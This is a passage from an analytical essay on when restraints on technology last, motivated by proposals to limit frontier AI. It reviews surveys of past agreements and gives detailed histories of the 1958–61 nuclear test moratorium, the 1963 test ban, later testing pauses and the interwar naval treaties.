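A smaller survey gives more attention to agreements that ended. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks when limits on AI should be relaxed and looks at how eight earlier agreements handled the question. Three had ended: START, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The other five are the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, the Paris climate agreement, and the ozone agreements, which Finke treats as one.

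None of the eight agreements sets conditions for judging its job done and ending it. Most instead set out how a single dissatisfied country may leave. Several arms control treaties allow this if "extraordinary events" have put a country's supreme interests at risk. The Paris and ozone agreements require only a waiting period of three or four years, followed by a year's notice. Under the Washington treaty, one country's notice would end the agreement for everyone two years later.

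Two of the agreements still in force are doubtful successes. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which no state has ever left. No country that has nuclear weapons has signed the 2017 treaty banning them, so it does not yet bind any of those countries.

The recommendations that follow have less support than they seem to. Finke rates possible exit terms partly by precedent and gives a fixed time limit the highest mark. Many treaties have had one, so governments evidently accept them. But START and New START both ended when their time ran out, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members extended it indefinitely after its first 25 years. The "high" rating for precedent reflects how often states have used a fixed term and is little evidence of whether one helps a restraint last.

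Finke would also leave out a withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up in AI. Finke's reasons include the relative success of the Washington treaty, compared with the disputes over withdrawals from the missile defence and non-proliferation treaties. Yet the Washington treaty ended on the first date its terms allowed. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, but the Biological Weapons Convention has the same kind of withdrawal clause. So few cases leave open whether such a clause helps, harms or makes no difference.

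Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The idea for the organisation comes from the ozone agreements, whose members first committed themselves to research and settled on binding limits two years later. Finke would reverse that order, setting limits on AI from the start and leaving the conditions for relaxing them until later. Countries could leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, a period based on estimates of how fast an outside country could build a large data centre.

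### Longer lists

Other researchers have looked for restraint outside the well-known treaties. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, including decisions that states took alone, coordinated agreements and restraints that outsiders imposed. The list includes subjective ratings of how strong each restraint was and how well it transfers to advanced AI. Maas says many of the cases need much more investigation.

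Maas's essay draws on varied examples, including Japan's 250-year restriction on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, a planned Soviet computer network that a committee cancelled, and an American scheme to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communication. Other examples are delays. Mechanised sawmills went unused in England for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, and political infighting slowed India's nuclear weapons programme, which eventually produced a bomb. The list therefore includes restraints that ended, but Maas presents them as evidence of how long people held back and doesn't compare them with the ones that lasted.

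The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a stricter rule for choosing cases. A case qualifies only if someone could expect to gain substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would not fall directly on them. This excludes people who gave up a technology because it was too expensive or because they feared it would hurt them. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching related work, then record how much value the actor gave up and why.

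AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, the project's running list, estimates the forgone value of geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) at one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, discusses this case along with nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, for example to test a vaccine. Nuclear power is an awkward example of a technology not pursued, since some thirty countries have built reactors. Korzekwa describes the project more loosely than the formal rule does, including hesitation and caution as well as refusal.

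AI Impacts wants to know when ethical concerns and risks to others can overcome a large incentive. Its selection rule usefully excludes technologies that nobody wanted, but it also excludes cases in which the incentive prevailed. Even if scientists' opposition helped to stop geoengineering, a researcher would still need to know how often scientists failed to stop a lucrative technology they opposed. Without those cases, the project can't estimate how much such opposition helps, however carefully it documents each success.

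Arguments that build on the case studies have the same problem. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay whose author had investigated some of these temptations, argues that regulation prevents innovation far more easily than it prevents an existing technology from spreading. This may well be true, since copying is usually easier than inventing. But testing it would require knowing how often each kind of regulation fails, which cannot be learned from a collection of resisted temptations.

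The political scientist Sarah Kreps started with a dataset of arms control agreements proposed since 1945. A list of proposals can include those that failed, so it comes closer than the others to Wald's record of how many bombers took off. But the dataset starts too late to include the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, and because it covers only agreements, it leaves out governments that quietly decided on their own not to build something.

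### Does history undercount restraint?

Maas uses those quiet decisions to argue the opposite. In an essay on Verfassungsblog, Maas points out that people often thought a technology was inevitable, and then nobody built it. Broken treaties are easier to remember than cancelled designs, but Maas also gives other reasons why later observers would miss such cases. Some decisions left no public record. Others did, but because the technology is absent today, it doesn't occur to anyone that it was ever a serious possibility.

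Even when historians know about a decision to restrain a technology, they may assume that the technology would never have worked. This reasoning can become circular, because every successful restraint then counts as proof that there was nothing to restrain. Maas concludes that there have probably been more cases of restraint than we know of, and that people should be slightly more optimistic about future restraint, though not highly optimistic about restraining AI.

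One objection is that many unbuilt technologies really were unpromising. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine, but weak batteries seem a likelier explanation. The two are hard to separate fully, because short range helped give electric cars their image, and sales to more buyers might have funded better batteries. Still, short range is a serious problem whatever a car's image. Maas accepts that perceived cost or unworkability explains some cases on the list, that infighting or political instability explains others, and that concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure seems to have been decisive in only a few.

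Suppose people build 60 tempting technologies and leave another 40 ideas unbuilt. Historians know about all 60 but only a quarter of the 40, so they count 10 restraints in 70 cases, or 14%. If all 40 ideas were tempting, the true rate of restraint is 40%, and Maas is right that history badly undercounts it. If only 10 were tempting, the true rate is also 10 in 70, and the historians' figure is correct by coincidence.

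The two errors cancel when the share of unbuilt ideas that historians know about equals the share that were tempting. Better records could make the estimate worse. If historians in the second version found half of the unbuilt ideas and counted them all as restraints, they would report 20 in 80, or 25%, nearly twice the true rate. Finding more cases helps only if someone also checks whether anybody had a good reason to want each technology.

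Nuclear weapons programmes are the strongest part of Maas's evidence because they largely pass that check. The weapons work and several states built them, yet most states that started or considered a programme gave it up. These decisions were not all acts of conscience, since some states may have found a programme too expensive or felt safe under an ally's protection, but few can have stopped because they thought the bomb was impossible.

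For most technologies, the best proof that an idea was promising is that somebody later built it and found it useful. The most successful restraints are therefore the hardest to verify, because if everyone has refrained from building something for eighty years, nobody has shown that it would have worked. It is easy to prove that a technology was tempting when one country held back for twenty years while its neighbour went ahead, but that restraint was less complete. A historian who insists on proof will thus leave out some of the best cases.

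The historical record probably undercounts restraint, though by less than a list of 160 candidates might suggest. Measuring the gap requires checking each candidate, and most of that work remains to be done.

Even a perfect count of restraints would not show what makes them last. In another invented example, there are 20 treaties and 40 private decisions by governments not to build something, and half of each kind last. All the treaties are well documented. A researcher who searches the archives for unbuilt technologies finds all 20 private decisions that lasted, but only 5 of the 20 that governments later reversed. The other 15 are easy to miss because once a government builds a weapon, historians write about how it was built, and the years of restraint look like slow progress.

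The researcher now knows of 45 restraints out of 60 instead of 20, so the estimate of how often restraint happens is much better. But private decisions now appear to last 80% of the time (20 of 25) and treaties only 50%, although the two are equally durable. Someone planning a restraint might conclude that treaties are a waste of effort. To avoid this, the researcher would have to search as hard for reversed decisions as for lasting ones, by checking whether anyone had earlier chosen not to build technologies that now exist.

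## Why did the 1958–61 nuclear test moratorium collapse when the 1963 treaty lasted?

Writers on AI seldom discuss the 1958–61 test moratorium, but it is the obvious case to compare with the 1963 test ban. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took part in both, and they disagreed about inspections throughout. The moratorium lasted 34 months, while the treaty was still in force 63 years after the three countries signed it.

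The most likely explanation is that the treaty required less than the moratorium. It allowed underground tests, so the three governments no longer had to agree on how to monitor them, and their weapons laboratories could keep working. The moratorium also lacked a binding text, but this probably mattered less than it seems, because several informal testing pauses that began in the 1990s have lasted for decades.

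### A pause without agreed terms

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Public fear of radioactive fallout grew, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced a halt to its own tests. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), President Eisenhower complained that the Soviets had just finished an unusually intense series. They had also reserved the right to resume if the United States went ahead with tests it had announced long before.

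The two leaders did agree with the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, to sponsor a meeting of scientists on how to detect tests. This Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer and studied four methods: sampling the air for radioactive debris, and recording sound waves, ground tremors and electromagnetic signals. The experts concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and how an international body would decide when a suspicious tremor called for an on-site inspection.

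On 22 August 1958, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower (1958) offered in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* to stop testing for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union tested. A treaty could then extend the suspension one year at a time if the inspection system was working and the parties were making progress on other arms control. Eisenhower's advisers had also considered nine months, but Goodpaster recorded in *Memorandum of Conference with the President* that this would make the United States seem to be pausing only until its next test series was ready.

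Khrushchev accepted 31 October as the date for talks but did not accept the moratorium, according to the foreword to Ogle (1985), *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing*, the official American history. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all hurried to test in September and October. The last American test was on 30 October, but the Soviets went on until 3 November. On 7 November Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, announced that the Soviet tests had released the United States from its offer, though it would hold off "for the time being". The Soviets then stopped too. So by the time all three states were pausing, the United States had declared itself free of an offer that the Soviet Union had never accepted.

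The American commitment then weakened further. In 1959 *Time* reported that Eisenhower had extended the one-year moratorium by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme. On 29 December, in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower declared the United States "free to resume" testing from the new year and promised only to announce any resumption in advance. Five days later Khrushchev pledged not to test unless the Western nations did, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

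France had promised nothing, and exploded its first bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960. Read literally, Khrushchev's pledge might have freed the Soviet Union to test, since a Western nation now had. But one could also argue that France had not resumed anything, because it had never tested before. There was no agreed text to settle which reading was right. The Soviet Union did not respond by testing at the time, but Khrushchev brought up the French test later.

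### An argument about earthquakes

The negotiators in Geneva were supposed to replace these declarations with a treaty. Their main difficulty was telling small underground explosions from earthquakes. In December 1958 the US Air Force office that tracked foreign tests analysed data from recent American underground explosions and concluded that the experts had been too optimistic about this. It also reported that earthquakes resembling a small explosion were much more common than the experts had assumed. Washington told the Soviet delegation in January. The Soviets called the findings a diversion and insisted that the experts' report be the only technical basis for the talks. John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, privately admitted that the reversal would look to them like a breach of faith.

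The Air Force's estimate of how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union was far too high, as Soviet scientists suspected. But the analysis was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the mistake, and meanwhile the estimate shaped American policy. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that inspectors would have to investigate about 1,715 events a year to have a real chance of catching a series of tests below five kilotons.

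A second worry was decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the tremor. According to one theory, a 100-kiloton explosion could produce the signal of a half-kiloton one. Robert Bacher, a physicist who reviewed the theory for the government, pointed out that hiding even ten kilotons would take a hole of about a million cubic metres. He thought this impractical but could find nothing wrong with the physics. After hearing all this, Eisenhower concluded that it seemed impossible to control underground tests.

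The two sides still came fairly close. The Soviets had wanted a veto over inspections, but in May 1959 Khrushchev suggested a fixed number of inspections a year, which would make voting on them unnecessary. In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban all tests except underground ones below about 20 kilotons. The Soviets agreed, provided everyone also paused the smaller tests while scientists studied how to detect them, and Eisenhower accepted a one-year pause. The leaders planned to settle the length of the pause and the number of inspections at a summit in Paris in May.

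On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed. It is hard to say whether the summit would otherwise have produced a treaty. In July the Soviets finally proposed a number of inspections, three a year, while the United States and Britain wanted 20. The gap was wide, but the leaders might have compromised if relations had been better.

### Both sides prepare to test

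By the middle of 1961 influential people in both governments wanted to test again. *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President's Adviser on Disarmament* recommended that the United States begin preparations. A panel of scientists told President Kennedy that there was no urgent technical need, and Kennedy feared the reaction abroad. In late July, *Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* described the resulting plan, which was to consider making stand-by preparations, as quietly as possible, for tests no earlier than 1962. In early August Kennedy told the National Security Council that the United States should clearly resume "fairly soon". The State Department's *August 1961* lists a memo of 18 August on a possible announcement.

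Khrushchev was moving faster. On 21 June he told a rally in Moscow that the Soviet Union would resume tests as soon as the United States did. Nineteen days later he summoned his weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them that testing would restart in the autumn, whatever the Americans did. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected that more tests were unnecessary, and Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people (Wellerstein 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*). Sakharov was the only one there to object openly, according to AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*.

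Someone at the meeting also proposed a 100-megaton bomb. According to a Russian account by PRoAtom, the laboratory played a more active part, and the final decision to resume testing came after its leaders had reported that such a bomb was feasible. PRoAtom also lists Sakharov among the bomb's supporters. The two accounts are compatible, since Sakharov lost the argument about testing and then managed the project.

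The Soviet government announced the end of its pause on 30 August, claiming that the Americans were about to test underground, and exploded the first bomb on 1 September, 53 days after the Kremlin meeting. Ogle counted 45 tests in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. The largest, on 30 October, yielded about 50 megatons (the American history gives 63). Its designers had built it in under four months, using a casing left over from a 1956 project. The size of the series suggests that much of the preparation had begun before July, but it is unclear when.

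The United States was only partly ready to resume testing. It tested underground in Nevada on 15 September, but the explosion was only 2.6 kilotons, and Kennedy had wanted one larger than the first Soviet test. It could not resume atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962, because it had dismantled most of its testing infrastructure during the moratorium.

The moratorium may have postponed tests more than it prevented them. The two superpowers carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962. Spread over the four years from 1959 to 1962, that is more than 50 a year, compared with an average of about 39 atmospheric tests a year by the three powers from 1953 to 1958. The comparison is rough because the later figure includes underground tests and testing might have sped up anyway.

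### Which explanation fits best?

Khrushchev gave his reasons a few days into the new test series, in two conversations with the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. According to the Soviet *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961), he complained that France had kept testing, that Western inspection amounted to espionage, and that the Soviet Union had carried out fewer tests than its rivals. He also linked the decision to Germany, where he wanted a peace treaty that would end the Western powers' occupation rights in West Berlin. The day before, according to the *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), he had cited the tests and Soviet mobilisation as a reply to American military moves.

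Khrushchev was not a reliable source. He told Nehru that the largest bomb in the series would be 20 megatons, when his scientists were already building one that would yield 50. His complaint about French testing is weak, because France had not tested since the Soviets threatened in May 1961 to resume testing if France continued. His complaint about the number of tests is stronger, because the Soviet Union had carried out about 70 and the United States nearly 200.

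The Berlin crisis explains the timing of the collapse better than anything else. Wellerstein calls it the real instigator, and it also increased American interest in testing. But a crisis is more likely to end a pause that powerful people already oppose. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that scientists and the military had pressed him to resume testing, and the Pentagon had pushed for tests since the pause began. If Khrushchev had waited, there is a fair chance that Kennedy would have ended the moratorium in 1962.

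Poor verification contributed to the collapse only indirectly. Neither side caught the other cheating, and when the Soviets resumed testing, American acoustic sensors detected the first explosion almost immediately. But the inspection dispute kept negotiators from turning the pause into a treaty, and it left American officials unable to rule out secret Soviet tests. When Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, raised this in April 1961, the head of the CIA answered that detecting a small test would be a "matter of luck". This uncertainty helped those who argued that waiting was too risky for the United States.

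The 170 control posts would not have detected the preparations either, because seismometers can detect an explosion but not the planning for one. Kennedy reached the same conclusion, and Time reported that in early 1962 he was demanding inspection for test preparations as well as for tests.

The moratorium was not a treaty, and a treaty with a notice period would have made a surprise resumption of testing harder to justify. Khrushchev gave about two days' warning, while the 1963 treaty requires three months. But he also broke an explicit promise he had made in January 1960. Breaking it lost him support, and Time described protests by anti-nuclear groups that had usually aimed their anger at the United States. A signed treaty would have made resuming tests somewhat more damaging to him, but it probably would not have stopped him in the middle of the Berlin crisis.

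### What changed by 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers closer to war than the Berlin crisis had, yet afterwards both were more interested in a test ban. They returned first to the inspection problem. The Americans reduced their demand from 20 inspections a year to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was privately willing to accept five. Khrushchev offered two or three and told the British ambassador that he would not add "a single one".

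Better science did not settle the dispute over inspections. An American research programme had by now found the error about Soviet earthquakes, and the Soviets argued that this made inspections unnecessary. The Americans still wanted them as a deterrent. Khrushchev regarded the inspectors as spies, with some reason, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. This is an instance of the transparency–security trade-off, in which monitoring that proves compliance also exposes military weakness.

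The 1963 treaty avoided the dispute over inspections by not banning underground tests. Each side could detect tests in the atmosphere, under water or in space well enough with its own monitoring systems, so inspectors did not need to enter the other's territory. Khrushchev publicly proposed such a ban on 2 July 1963. American, British and Soviet negotiators began work in Moscow on 15 July, and the three countries signed the treaty on 5 August.

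The United States had suggested versions of this design in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the Soviet Union had rejected all of them. The 1961 offer came two days after the Soviet Union resumed testing and relied on national monitoring alone. A verifiable limited ban was therefore available for four years before the 1963 agreement, so its technical merits alone can't explain the timing.

Politics explains more of the timing. After secret correspondence with Khrushchev, Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech in June 1963 and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. The Soviet Union was quarrelling with China, and the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China. Both superpowers had also just finished huge test series, which probably made it easier to give up atmospheric tests, though it is hard to know how much this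 mattered.

Kennedy also had to win over people who had opposed the moratorium. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had argued in April that the country needed to test "in all environments". They accepted the treaty on conditions that included continued underground testing, better monitoring and readiness to resume atmospheric tests. The United States had let its testing capability decay during the moratorium and did not want that to happen again. The readiness programme kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff available until 1993 and cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion in total.

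The treaty needed the Senate's approval, and the Senate insisted on a right to withdraw. Harriman, with China in mind, wanted a clause that tied withdrawal to nuclear explosions. The Soviets objected, and the two sides agreed to allow withdrawal over "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. An explicit right to withdraw was therefore one of the conditions for a binding commitment, and none of the three original parties has used it in 63 years.

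### A ban that moved testing underground

France and China refused to sign the 1963 treaty. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, while France carried out 50 in the Pacific. The treaty lasted despite these tests, which is further evidence that French tests did not end the moratorium. However, the parties to the treaty may have found outsiders' tests easier to tolerate because they could keep developing their own weapons through underground tests.

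The three original parties kept developing nuclear weapons after the 1963 treaty, and carried out more than a thousand underground tests over the next three decades. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty even contributed to the arms race by making such tests routine. The 150-kiloton cap in the 1974 treaty, which Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* mentions, still allowed explosions ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

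The treaty was still a real restraint. The three states had carried out 231 atmospheric tests in six years, and they gave up atmospheric testing, which spared people a great deal of fallout. American health researchers have tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Underground tests were also more expensive, so the parties gave up something of value. But a study that records 1963 as a successful "nuclear test ban" will credit the treaty's features with more than they achieved, because they stopped tests in three environments and testing moved to the fourth, underground.

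### Have other informal pauses lasted?

If the first moratorium collapsed because it was informal, later pauses without a binding treaty should have collapsed too, and some did. The table includes the main pauses by the five states that had tested by 1964. For pauses still in effect, it counts the duration from the last test.

| State | Pause | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | March–September 1958 | 6 months | Ended while the United States and Britain were still testing |
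| United States, Britain, Soviet Union | November 1958–September 1961 | 34 months | Ended when the Soviet Union resumed |
| Soviet Union | August 1985–February 1987 | 19 months | Ended after the United States declined to join |
| France | April 1992–September 1995 | 41 months | Ended with a final series of tests |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | Since October 1990 | 36 years | Still running |
| Britain | Since November 1991 | 35 years | Still running |
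| United States | Since September 1992 | 34 years | Still running |
| France | Since January 1996 | 30 years | Still running |
| China | Since July 1996 | 30 years | Still running |

The last five rows alone would make informal pauses look very durable, but these cases are few and not independent. Each government has watched the others, and Britain had been testing at the American site in Nevada, so it could hardly have continued without the United States.

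Even so, the five cases are enough to refute the claim that an informal pause must soon collapse. Comparing all four kinds of restraint shows that formal features explain little about which ones last.

| Restraint | Bans underground tests | Legally binding | On-site inspections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–61 moratorium | Yes | No | No | Collapsed |
| 1963 treaty | No | Yes | No | In force |
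| Pauses since the 1990s | Yes | No | No | Still running |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Yes | Only if it enters into force | Only if it enters into force | Never took effect |

The 1958–61 moratorium and the current pauses match on all three features, but only the moratorium collapsed, so something else must explain the difference. The end of the Cold War is an obvious candidate. Another is that governments needed tests less, because they had decades of data and could simulate explosions on computers. France broke its first pause to carry out a last series of tests, and China also finished a series before it stopped.

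The United States may be maintaining its pause partly to keep its technical lead. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that specialists expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, which would let them catch up. But this can't be the whole explanation, because China has also held back. It has carried out only 45 tests, against more than a thousand by the United States, so it had more to learn from further testing. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1961, but it resumed testing.

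The current pauses are also more formal than the first one. Congress imposed the American halt by law in 1992, and all five states signed the comprehensive treaty in 1996. Under general treaty law, a state that has signed a treaty should not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. The comparison therefore shows that a pause can last without a binding test ban in force, but it is weaker evidence about whether a pause based only on speeches would last.

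### The comprehensive treaty and the pauses in late 2026

The comprehensive treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty allows. It nearly failed at the start because the conference that negotiated it required consensus and could not reach it. Its supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. President Clinton signed it two weeks later with the pen Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

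Thirty years on, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force. It requires ratification by 44 named states, and those that have not ratified include the United States and China. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. *30 years later* (2026), by the campaign group International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, counts the treaty as functioning because its signatories are complying with it. Both descriptions are fair. Under the definitions used here, the treaty is a never-adopted proposal, while the five pauses, which forbid nearly the same thing, are survivors.

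Better monitoring has not been enough to bring the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty into force. Burr and Montford reported that by 2003 monitors could detect tests above one kiloton in any environment with high probability, far better than the experts of 1958 had hoped. Opponents in Washington still called the treaty unverifiable, and the argument moved to smaller explosions as detection improved.

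The pauses came under strain in late 2025, when President Trump ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the military, is responsible for warhead tests, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missiles. Russia also threatened to resume testing. Trump accused Russia and China of testing already, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). By autumn 2026, none of the five had openly returned to explosive testing.

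The old dispute about decoupling has returned too. On 30 September 2026 the agency that runs the American warhead programme set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) explained that the blast imitated the kind of muffled test that China is alleged to be conducting in secret. The international monitoring system is short of money, according to *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026). *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that in October the United States was pressing China to agree to visits to each other's nuclear sites.

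## Why did naval arms limits hold for over a decade and then end in 1936?

The naval treaties between the world wars were far more formal than the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, which rested on a few speeches. Their ratified texts set exact tonnages and detailed rules for scrapping battleships. The treaties limited the world's largest navies for more than thirteen years, then ended lawfully after Japan gave notice.

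Japan left the naval treaties mainly because its navy would no longer accept a smaller fleet than its rivals had, and by 1934 the navy had enough political power at home to get its way. The dates in the treaties affected when Japan left more than whether it left. Gaps in the limits are a weaker explanation, because the negotiators had closed the largest gap in 1930.

### A bargain over battleships

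In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships that they could hardly afford or did not want to pay for. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) reports that the navy was the largest single expense in the American budget and was even more dominant in Japan's. That November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington. He proposed that everyone stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and named existing ones to scrap. The three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy in February 1922, and it took effect in August 1923.

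The Washington Naval Treaty, reprinted in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000 (60% of the American allowance), and France and Italy 175,000 each. A new capital ship could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of at most 16 inches. The treaty also banned new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions, including two ships for Britain. Each government had to tell the others when it began a replacement and how large the ship would be. No inspectors checked these reports, but a battleship would have been hard to hide.

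Japan's navy had wanted 70%. American and Japanese war planners both assumed a great battle in the Pacific, and Japanese strategists doubted that 60% would be enough to win it. According to Roger Dingman, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2010, Japan accepted the lower ratio in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and several Japanese island groups, but not Hawaii. Without better forward bases, an American fleet would be weaker by the time it reached Japanese waters.

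The Japanese navy minister, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, also saw an advantage in the ratio itself. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) recounts that he told colleagues Japan was much weaker than the United States and Britain and would benefit from keeping them "tied down". In an unlimited race, Japan might have had much less than 60%.

The treaty would last until at least 31 December 1936. If no country gave notice to end it by the end of 1934, it would continue until two years after one did. Notice from any one country would end the treaty for all five, and they had to meet within a year of that notice.

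### Competition moves to cruisers

The Washington treaty limited a cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but put no limit on how many a country could build. Navies soon treated the maximum size as the standard. Costlow cites the naval historian Stephen Roskill's view that the conference ensured cruisers would become substantially larger and more heavily armed. Japan came to lead in the design of heavy cruisers, which its navy meant to use in place of the battleships it could not have.

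The freeze on bases added to the demand for cruisers. In 1925 the head of the American navy recommended several ways to make up for the lost bases, including 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns. Britain, however, wanted to keep 70 cruisers and limit their size. The freeze, which had won Japan's agreement in 1922, therefore made a new agreement harder to reach when the three main naval powers met at Geneva in 1927 to extend the limits to smaller ships.

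Geneva also failed for less strategic reasons. According to Dingman, each delegation misjudged what the others cared about. Just before the talks, an American admiral threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth", and later the senior American diplomat lost his temper with the British in public. President Coolidge and the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, had not staked their reputations on the talks and did little to rescue them. The failure alarmed few people, partly because peace campaigners thought the Washington system was strong enough to survive it.

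### What the London treaty fixed and left open

By 1930 the stock-market crash had given governments another reason to save money. They had also learned from Geneva and sent more senior politicians to the next conference, in London, where Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald led the British delegation. The resulting treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the ban on new battleships to the end of 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy. It also removed nine capital ships from combat service and set tonnage limits for the smaller ships of the three largest navies.

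| Type of ship | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan's share of the American figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

Japan's navy got almost exactly the overall share it had demanded, but only 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides considered essential. The negotiators softened this limit by delaying American construction. The United States planned to have 15 of its 18 heavy cruisers by 1935 and could not complete the last until 1938, so Japan would have about 72% of the American heavy cruiser tonnage in 1935 and a smaller share after that.

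The delay made the treaty easier to accept in 1930 but caused problems later. The treaty required a new conference in 1935, just before Japan's relative position was due to worsen. It also stated that nothing the parties had accepted should prejudice their positions at that conference, so Japan could reopen the whole question.

France and Italy did not accept the limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so the treaty included an escalator clause. If one of the three main powers believed that an outsider's new ships materially affected its security, it could announce an increase in its own fleet, and the other two could then increase theirs in proportion. Britain could therefore respond to French or Italian building without leaving the treaty, but a rivalry in the Mediterranean could also raise the limits in the Pacific.

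Unlike the Washington treaty, most of the London treaty would simply expire at the end of 1936 unless the parties agreed on something new.

### How the limits ended

The London treaty nearly failed in Tokyo. The chief of the naval staff, Katō Kanji, opposed it, and Prime Minister Hamaguchi overcame his opposition only after the emperor asked for every effort to conclude a treaty. Critics then accused the cabinet of usurping the emperor's right of supreme command over the armed forces. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, public opinion and the last of Japan's elder statesmen helped the cabinet prevail, and Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October 1930. About six weeks later a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who eventually died of his wounds. Over the next few years, Katō Kanji's faction pushed supporters of the treaties out of influential posts in the navy.

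Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and later left the League of Nations. In 1934 it called for a "common upper limit", the same maximum for the three largest navies, and the United States and Britain refused. On 29 December, two days before the deadline, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Japan said that it wanted to abolish the ratios and that it had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. In his reply, *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934), Hull accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty and pointed out that the limits would still apply for two years.

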